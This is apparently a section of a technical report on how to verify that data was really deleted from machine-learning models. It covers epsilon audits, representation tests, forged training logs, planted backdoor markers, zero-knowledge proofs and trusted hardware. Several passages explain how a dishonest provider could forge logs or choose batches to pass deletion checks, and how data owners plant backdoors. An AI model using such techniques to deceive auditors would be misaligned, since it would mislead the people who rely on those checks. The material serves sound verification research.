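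All these tests examine a finished model. In July 2026, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested the deletion procedure itself by running it many times. They measured $\epsilon$, the number that certified deletion uses to limit how far the result may differ from retraining. Their audit gives a lower bound, a value that the true $\epsilon$ exceeds with 95% confidence:

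1. The auditor divides a pool of records into batches and picks half of them at random.
2. The developer's program trains a model on the retain set and the chosen batches, then deletes the chosen batches.
3. The auditor guesses from the resulting model which batches were chosen, skipping the uncertain ones.
4. After many such runs, the auditor converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on $\epsilon$.

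The conversion is easiest to follow with two batches, one of which is chosen. If deletion always ends within $\epsilon$ of the same retrained model, the two possible results are within $2\epsilon$ of each other. The auditor can then be right with a probability of at most

$$\frac{e^{2\epsilon}}{1+e^{2\epsilon}}$$

If an auditor is right 90% of the time, then $e^{2\epsilon}$ is at least 9, so $\epsilon$ is at least about 1.1, without accounting for lucky guesses.

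On CIFAR-100, with a random tenth of the training images as the pool, the bound was about 80 for both gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set. At such values, the definition offers no practical protection. A Newton-style correction was worst, at 142.5. Its proof of certified deletion requires a convex loss, and the network's loss was not convex. Results varied greatly with the data. On a small language model trained on Shakespeare, gradient ascent had a bound of only 0.17.

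The audit found very low bounds for two certified methods for deep networks, which is consistent with their proofs but does little to confirm them. For one method, the bound stayed near zero even with settings where the proof guaranteed only $\epsilon = 100{,}000$, which is no protection. Either the method deletes data much better than its proof guarantees, or the auditor missed most of what remained. In a simpler convex test with a guarantee of $\epsilon = 10$, the best lower bound was 2.5. The audit therefore works well for refuting claims of deletion but provides little support for them.

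The auditor also has to know the starting weights and the order of the training data, and be able to repeat training and deletion with different data. The tests of uncertified methods used 50 runs to calibrate the guesses and 10 to score them. That many runs is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

### Measuring what changed inside the model

Comparing the model before and after deletion takes less computation because it requires no retraining. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, November 2026) proposes one version of this test, called Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV). RUV requires both models' hidden activations on inputs that the tester chooses, but not their weights, gradients or training logs.

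For each deleted record, RUV measures changes in which units respond strongly to it, the direction of its internal representation, which other records are its nearest neighbours, and how closely records of the same class surround it. If a picture has four nearest neighbours before deletion and four afterwards, and two appear in both sets, then two of the six distinct neighbours are shared and the neighbour score is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67.

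Any further training changes a network a little, so RUV subtracts the average change for an equal number of similar retained records. It then shuffles the labels "deleted" and "retained" many times to find out how large a difference arises by chance. The model passes if at least two of the four measures clearly exceed that level.

On three image datasets, RUV recognized 98.9% of deletions of whole classes and 94.9% of deletions of individual records. It also rejected almost all the models whose outputs a dishonest provider had faked, although about 97% of these models had passed the output tests. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the records it was supposed to delete, which changes its representations but strengthens its memory of those records. RUV rejected this model more than 90% of the time.

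However, the test often passes incomplete deletions. When the developer deleted only three quarters of the requested records, RUV still passed 84% of the class requests and 65% of the record requests. It also passed SCRUB, SSD and subtraction of logged updates about 98% to 99% of the time for class requests, although Yong and colleagues found that all three produce models unlike retrained ones. RUV can show that a deletion method changed how a model represents the right records, but not that retraining would have changed the model in the same way.

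### How many records a test needs

A test may find nothing because it is too small. Researchers often set a membership attack so that it wrongly flags 1% of the records a model never saw, then count how many of the deleted records it flags. After a perfect deletion, the attack should flag 1% of the deleted records as well.

Suppose a faulty deletion leaves traces that raise the rate to 2%. With 100 deleted records, the tester expects two flags instead of one, and there is a 13% chance of seeing none at all. Even a result of no flags is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. To distinguish a rate $p_1$ from the false alarm rate $p_0$ with 80% probability, while accepting a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, the tester needs about

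$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

records. For 2% against 1%, this is about 800. For 1.1% against 1%, it is about 63,000.

*Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses 5,000 deleted and 5,000 unseen records where it can. If a test of that size wrongly flags exactly 1% of the unseen records as training data, it will usually detect a difference when it flags 1.4% or more of the deleted ones. But it could easily miss ten deleted records that the model still remembers perfectly, because they would raise the rate only to about 1.2%. Finding no signal therefore tells us only about the deleted records on average. The test can reveal almost nothing about a single withdrawn article. The tester could split the article into passages, but they would not count as independent records.

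The number of tests also limits audits of $\epsilon$. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tried an older method that distinguishes between pairs of deleted models. After 10 runs without a mistake, its lower bound on $\epsilon$ was still zero. In the convex tests, with 200,000 test cases, the highest bound it could give was about 10.2.

### When there is no retrained model to compare with

Probes and output distances are most informative when the results can be compared with those from a model retrained without the data, but developers of large language models usually can't afford the retraining. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* notes that researchers rely on benchmark scores instead. Yoon and colleagues argue that testers should at least use the strongest reasonable substitute for a retrained model and state what it is. Internal tests can still be run on larger models. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation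 with TRIAGE* (2026) examines 12 methods on models with up to 32 billion parameters, checking whether unlearning leaves a structural footprint and whether that footprint is localized. However, a footprint alone doesn't show what the model would have been like without the data.

A single retrained copy would not be enough for comparison, because its scores depend partly on chance. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) inserts invented facts into the training text of nine small language models, then repeats the training without them to get a reference. When the researchers rebuilt the reference with new random choices, the score for an individual fact shifted by 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. In one family of models the figure was 2.92 nats, a factor of about 18. If the gap between a model and its reference is smaller than these shifts,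 it may be due to chance.

Tests on small models can supply some of the missing evidence. A developer can train one small model with a source and another without it, apply the deletion method to the first, and reject the method if it fails. Ghosal and colleagues did this with the Harry Potter books. It is harder to infer from success on a small model that the method will work on a large one, because larger models leaked less in tests by Shilov and colleagues but could still complete more of the deleted biographies in tests by Krishnan and colleagues. A small model may also never have memorized the source, in which case the test would not show whether the method can remove it from a large model that has.

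If the developer used the data only in fine-tuning, a better option is to return to a saved checkpoint and repeat the fine-tuning without the data. This takes modest compute and gives a true retrained model for that stage. In the basic version of FlexOlmo, the model without the expert trained on the data already serves as the reference.

For data from the main training run, a developer could plant invented records in advance. Auditors of differential privacy already use such records, called canaries, and can test many of them in a single training run. Half of the canaries would go into the training data as removable sources, and the other half would stay out. If the deletion works, the model should treat both halves alike after the developer deletes the first half. This test needs no retrained model, but it only measures how well the method deletes canaries. A real article with many paraphrases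 elsewhere in the data may be harder to remove.

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), researchers removed a fact about the Eiffel Tower from a language model with half a billion parameters, and the loss on that fact rose from 0.05 to 8.91. When they then removed two unrelated facts, the loss on the Eiffel Tower fact fell to 4.85 without any training on it. A developer who keeps deleting data from the same model would have to retest the earlier deletions after each new one.

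## Proving to an outsider that a deletion took place

A newspaper that has withdrawn an article can't run most of these tests, because it has no copy of the model. It can only send queries to the provider's service, and the provider controls the answers. The provider may delete the wrong file by mistake, or dishonestly change nothing because retraining is expensive and deletion can make the model worse. The internal test by Zhou and colleagues catches most faked answers, but only if someone runs both the old and the new model and gets accurate readings of their activations. The newspaper therefore needs evidence of what the provider did.

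### Why weights and training logs are not enough

Suppose the provider gives a verifier the final weights and a complete training log, with the batch used at each step and the weights before and after it. The verifier can repeat any step and compare the results. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that even this does not prove deletion, because different data can produce the same update.

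A toy model shows how a provider can pass the check without changing the model. The model is a single number that starts at 1, and each step moves it halfway towards the average of a batch. The batches (2, 12) and (6, 8) both average 7, so either one moves the model to 4. A provider who has to delete the 12 can leave the model alone and replace (2, 12) with (6, 8) in the log. Every step still passes the check, and the 12 no longer appears in the log.

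Larger batches make such replacements easier to find. If updates from single records have a total variance of $\sigma^2$, the chance that the average update of a batch of $b$ records lies further than $\epsilon$ from the expected update is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\epsilon^2}$$

With $\sigma^2=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this limit is 10% for 1,000 records and 1% for 10,000. Two large batches from the same kind of data will therefore usually have almost the same effect. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network for handwritten digits and, with batches of 1,000 images, reproduced single training steps with an error of about 0.000001.

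The argument assumes that training averages over batches, that the provider holds the full log and can choose the replacement batches, and that the verifier accepts small errors. These errors occur because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that auditors can check only the deletion procedure, not its result. They also reject definitions of deletion based on closeness to a retrained model, since a provider could satisfy them without changing anything. This rejection seems too strong for definitions that compare whole distributions of models, because a provider who picks a batch to imitate a deleted record is not training at random. But an observer can't tell from one set of weights which procedure produced it, so even a provider using a certified method needs evidence that it ran the method.

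### How easily a verifier could catch a forged log

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much error a verifier has to accept. They repeated training steps on four networks with up to 5.7 million parameters. At ordinary 32-bit precision, honest repetitions differed by at most about 0.000001. Forgeries that replaced a whole batch had errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest error, so a well-informed verifier would catch them.

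The gap between forged and honest errors narrows when the forger has to replace only one record. With batches of 100 and bfloat16, a less exact number format common in large-scale training, some forgeries had errors about as small as honest errors. But the quality of the forgeries varied a lot during training, and the forger has to succeed every time the record appears.

Choosing the threshold is also difficult. For the digit network, honest repetitions on one type of processor differed by about 0.00000001, but repetitions on another type could differ by 100 times as much. A verifier who set the threshold from the first figure would reject an honest provider with different hardware. Baluta and colleagues had argued for accepting no error, which Suliman and colleagues consider too strict as a general rule. Suliman and colleagues did get identical results with the same hardware and software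 once they switched off automatic tuning, as Abdullah X did when replaying language model training.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, asked how common suitable replacement records are. They proved that, under mild conditions, the volume of records that reproduce an update to within $\epsilon$ shrinks at least as fast as

$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where $d$ is the number of values in a record and $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which changing the record hardly changes its gradient. If $d-r=20$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this is $10^{-20}$, ignoring constants. A forger would have to use very unusual records, which an auditor could look for. But this is a result about records drawn at random from a well-spread distribution. Real collections contain near-copies, such as a news agency report that 50 papers printed with small changes, and those make good replacements.

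*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported the most pessimistic result. It showed that a dishonest provider could pass both checks that replay a log and checks that rely on planted markers while preserving information from the supposedly deleted data. Demanding zero error does not solve this, because the provider can really retrain without the deleted records but choose among the remaining ones to keep much of the deleted records' effect. The log is then accurate, so replaying it will reveal no mistake.

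An audit therefore has to cover how the provider chose the batches as well as what was in them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the provider has no batches to choose if every update uses the whole dataset. The same should be true of ridge regression with stored sums.

### Markers planted by the data owner

To prepare for a dispute, a data owner can plant a backdoor in some of her records before handing them over. In the usual scheme, she does this by, for example, adding a small pattern to the corner of some photographs and deliberately mislabeling them. After requesting deletion, she checks whether the pattern still makes the model give the wrong label. If a model without the backdoor would give that label 10% of the time, five hits in five independent tests would happen by chance once in 100,000 cases. Such a result would be strong evidence that the provider had not deleted the marked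 records.

The pattern no longer working is much weaker evidence of deletion, because the rest of her data may still influence the model. With approximate methods, the marker can disappear well before the influence of her ordinary records does. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) adds that most such schemes cover only a small set of records chosen in advance, so they can't help someone who did not expect to withdraw.

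*Really Unlearned?* (2024) describes a test in which the data owner asks the provider to delete certain "trigger" samples, then tests a different "reaction" sample whose prediction depends on them. This makes it harder for the provider to pass by changing its answers only for the records named in the request.

In self-supervised model seeding (*SMS*; Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each user hides a secret marker, or seed, such as a pattern of changed pixels, in her own genuine records without altering the labels. The provider trains the model on its normal task and, at the same time, on a second task that makes its internal representation encode the whole record, including the seed. The user trains a small verifier to recognize the seed in the model's outputs. If the deletion works, the verifier should no longer find the seed.

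This links the marker to the data the user cares about. Wang and colleagues report that it works for both exact and approximate deletion on three datasets. A larger seed is easier to verify but also easier for the provider to notice. The scheme assumes that the provider trains honestly, including on the extra task, and cheats only when asked to delete. It also makes the model store more about every record than its normal task requires, even though the aim is to verify deletion.

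### An audit signal that can reveal the deletion

For language models, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose auditability as a design goal alongside forgetting, general performance and resistance to membership attacks. Their audit compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each of the $|A|$ tokens of an answer:

$$G=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\left[\log p_{\text{old}}(y_t)-\log p_{\text{new}}(y_t)\right]$$

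If the old model gives every token a probability of 50% and the new one gives 5%, $G$ is about 2.3. The audit succeeds if $G$ is clearly higher for deleted data than for retained data.

Some post-hoc methods leave no such gap. A further round of training, GapWiden, therefore raises $G$ to at least 6 on the forget set and keeps it near zero on the retain set. A gap of 6 means the typical token has become about 400 times less likely. Retraining would rarely reduce its probability that much.

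Stronger evidence of deletion also makes it easier for an attacker to work out whose data the provider deleted. Tiwary and colleagues measured the attacker's advantage as the distance between an attack's AUC and 0.5. GapWiden raised this advantage from 0.10 to 0.30 for gradient ascent. They then added GapVeil, which has the old model draft each answer, rejects drafts with a large gap, and tries again with the rejected words blocked. Adding GapVeil reduced the advantage to between 0.11 and 0.15 for all eleven methods tested.

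The combination worked well on all four goals when tested on TOFU with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. But on news articles, where the deleted and retained texts overlap, the average score for retained knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

The method is fundamentally flawed as proof for an outsider, though, because it only suppresses the data. The old model still contains the data and continues to generate the answers. The provider also calculates $G$ itself, so the newspaper has to trust the result. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained the weights might use the gap between the two models to extract the data someone asked to delete, so both models have to stay private.

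### Signed logs

A digital signature on a training log shows who issued the log and that nobody has changed it since, but a provider can sign a false log. Signing is most useful if the provider also publishes a fingerprint of the log before any deletion request arrives. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the number. The provider then can't swap a batch in the old log without being caught. But retraining produces a new log, and a signature can't show that the provider chose the new batches fairly.

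An auditor also has to check the entries by repeating training steps. If training makes ten passes through the data, each record appears in ten steps. An auditor who repeats a random 10% of all steps has a 65% chance of including at least one of those ten, while repeating 1% gives a chance of about 10%. The auditor needs the training data and the saved weights for each step checked, which a provider may be reluctant to share if it considers both confidential.

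### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show, without revealing the data or the weights, that it carried out a computation correctly. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the dataset and model. It then proves that the new model results from the stated training procedure on the committed data.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, designed such a proof for retraining after a deletion. Every record $z_i$ has a hidden bit $b_i$, which is 1 if the record stays and 0 if the provider has to delete it. For a batch, the proved update uses the gradient

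$$\frac{1}{\sum_i b_i}\sum_i b_i\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

so deleted records contribute nothing. The dataset's commitment never changes, which stops the provider from quietly adding records, and outsiders can't see which records it deleted or how many.

The design also uses random numbers that anyone can verify, so the provider can't choose the batches. With 1,024 records and batches of 10, a provider trying to forge a batch could otherwise pick from about $3\times10^{23}$ combinations. Public randomness limits each pass to 103 batches, all fixed in advance.

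Near-copies of the deleted record remain a problem. The provider can prove which records have almost the same gradient as it, but those records may belong to other people who want them kept. The proof also cannot stop a provider from keeping a secret copy of the data.

The proofs take a lot of computation. The table combines the results for zkUnlearner with figures for larger models from the survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) and from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

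| What the provider proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One training step on 50 records | 4 hidden neurons | 0.94 seconds |
| One fine-tuning step with a LoRA adapter | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |
| The loss on a 512-token text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds (main operations only) |
| One pass over a 2,048-token prompt | 13 billion parameters | just under 15 minutes |

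It takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a fine-tuning step as to run it. At that rate, proving a 10,000-step fine-tuning run would take two to four weeks on one graphics processor. That might be acceptable for a small adapter, but Liang and colleagues say that proving the full training of a large language model would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

One proposal is to prove something about the finished model instead. The provider commits to the weights before the auditor chooses some texts, so it can't adjust the model to them. The provider then proves the model's loss on those texts. An auditor could use this to get a trustworthy measurement of the model's loss on the withdrawn article. But this is still an output test, with the same limits as any other, and it does not prove which data trained the model.

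The newspaper also needs to know that the service runs the model covered by the proof. This requires a proof for each answer, and producing these proofs has been far too slow for ordinary use. It may be getting much faster. Xia and colleagues list a figure of 53 tokens per second, from the company Attestable, for a model with 31 billion parameters.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying the program. A provider could carry out the deletion there and give the newspaper the signed statement. Xia and colleagues describe this as faster than cryptographic proofs, but outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the protected area.

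The hardware also confirms only that a program ran. If the provider supplies the batches, it can still choose ones that preserve the deleted data's influence, so the program has to draw the batches itself or use public randomness as zkUnlearner does.

### What built-in designs leave to inspect

Most of these schemes try to prove that a provider retrained a whole model. Built-in designs could reduce what has to be proved. With SISA, as Wang and colleagues note in *zkUnlearner*, the provider only has to prove that it retrained the constituent models that had used the deleted data. A request affecting one of 20 shards would need a twentieth of the full proving work. But if proving takes 1,000 times as long as training, that would still take 50 times as long as training the entire system once.

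Other designs replace retraining with a change that an auditor can see in the stored files. Nobody seems to have tested such inspections against a dishonest provider, so the comparison below is based on how the designs work.

| Design | What an auditor can inspect | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression with stored sums | The sums before and after, which must differ by exactly the deleted record's share | Influence on the features, if they were learned from the record |
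| FlexOlmo | The list of experts and router embeddings in use | Copies in the public text, effects of joint router tuning |
| LMLM | The database, which should have no entry for the fact | The fact in the weights or in a related entry |
| NULLs, sinks set to zero | The zeros at the article's sinks | Details in the shared backbone |
| NULLs, sinks switched off | A line in the settings | Everything, since the operator can switch them on again |
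| GRAM | The missing module | Influence of topic data on the shared weights |

A destroyed expert is the easiest of these to check, partly because the data owner trained it and knows which file has to disappear. The auditor should compare the fingerprints of all remaining files with an approved list, not just search for the deleted file's fingerprint, because changing a single number in the expert would give it a new fingerprint that the search would miss.

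An empty search result proves that a row is gone from a database, but the auditor also has to look for related entries. In Raeesi and Roed's audit, the model sometimes still produced the answer by using such entries.

In NULLs, an auditor who knows the article's identifier and the random number generator can work out the positions of its 100 sinks and check that the weights there are zero. The article's stored embedding should be gone too.

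None of these inspections can show which weights the data influenced during training. A provider might have applied the masks incorrectly, or not at all, and the designated module would still be missing after deletion. With a basic FlexOlmo model, the developer can publish the public model's fingerprint before the newspaper hands over its unpublished archive. An unchanged fingerprint is then good evidence that the archive never influenced the public part. NULLs and GRAM have no earlier version to fingerprint, because their shared weights train alongside the removable parts. Checking them for leakage would require an audit of the whole training run, or planted sources that the auditor can test after deletion.

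Proving that no copies remain is even harder. An auditor can confirm that an expert is missing from one server, but the provider may have it in a backup, in a fine-tuned version or on another machine. Trusted hardware could sign the fingerprints of all the files it loads to answer a query, so the newspaper would know its expert played no part in that answer. The provider could still have a copy on a disk that nobody inspected.
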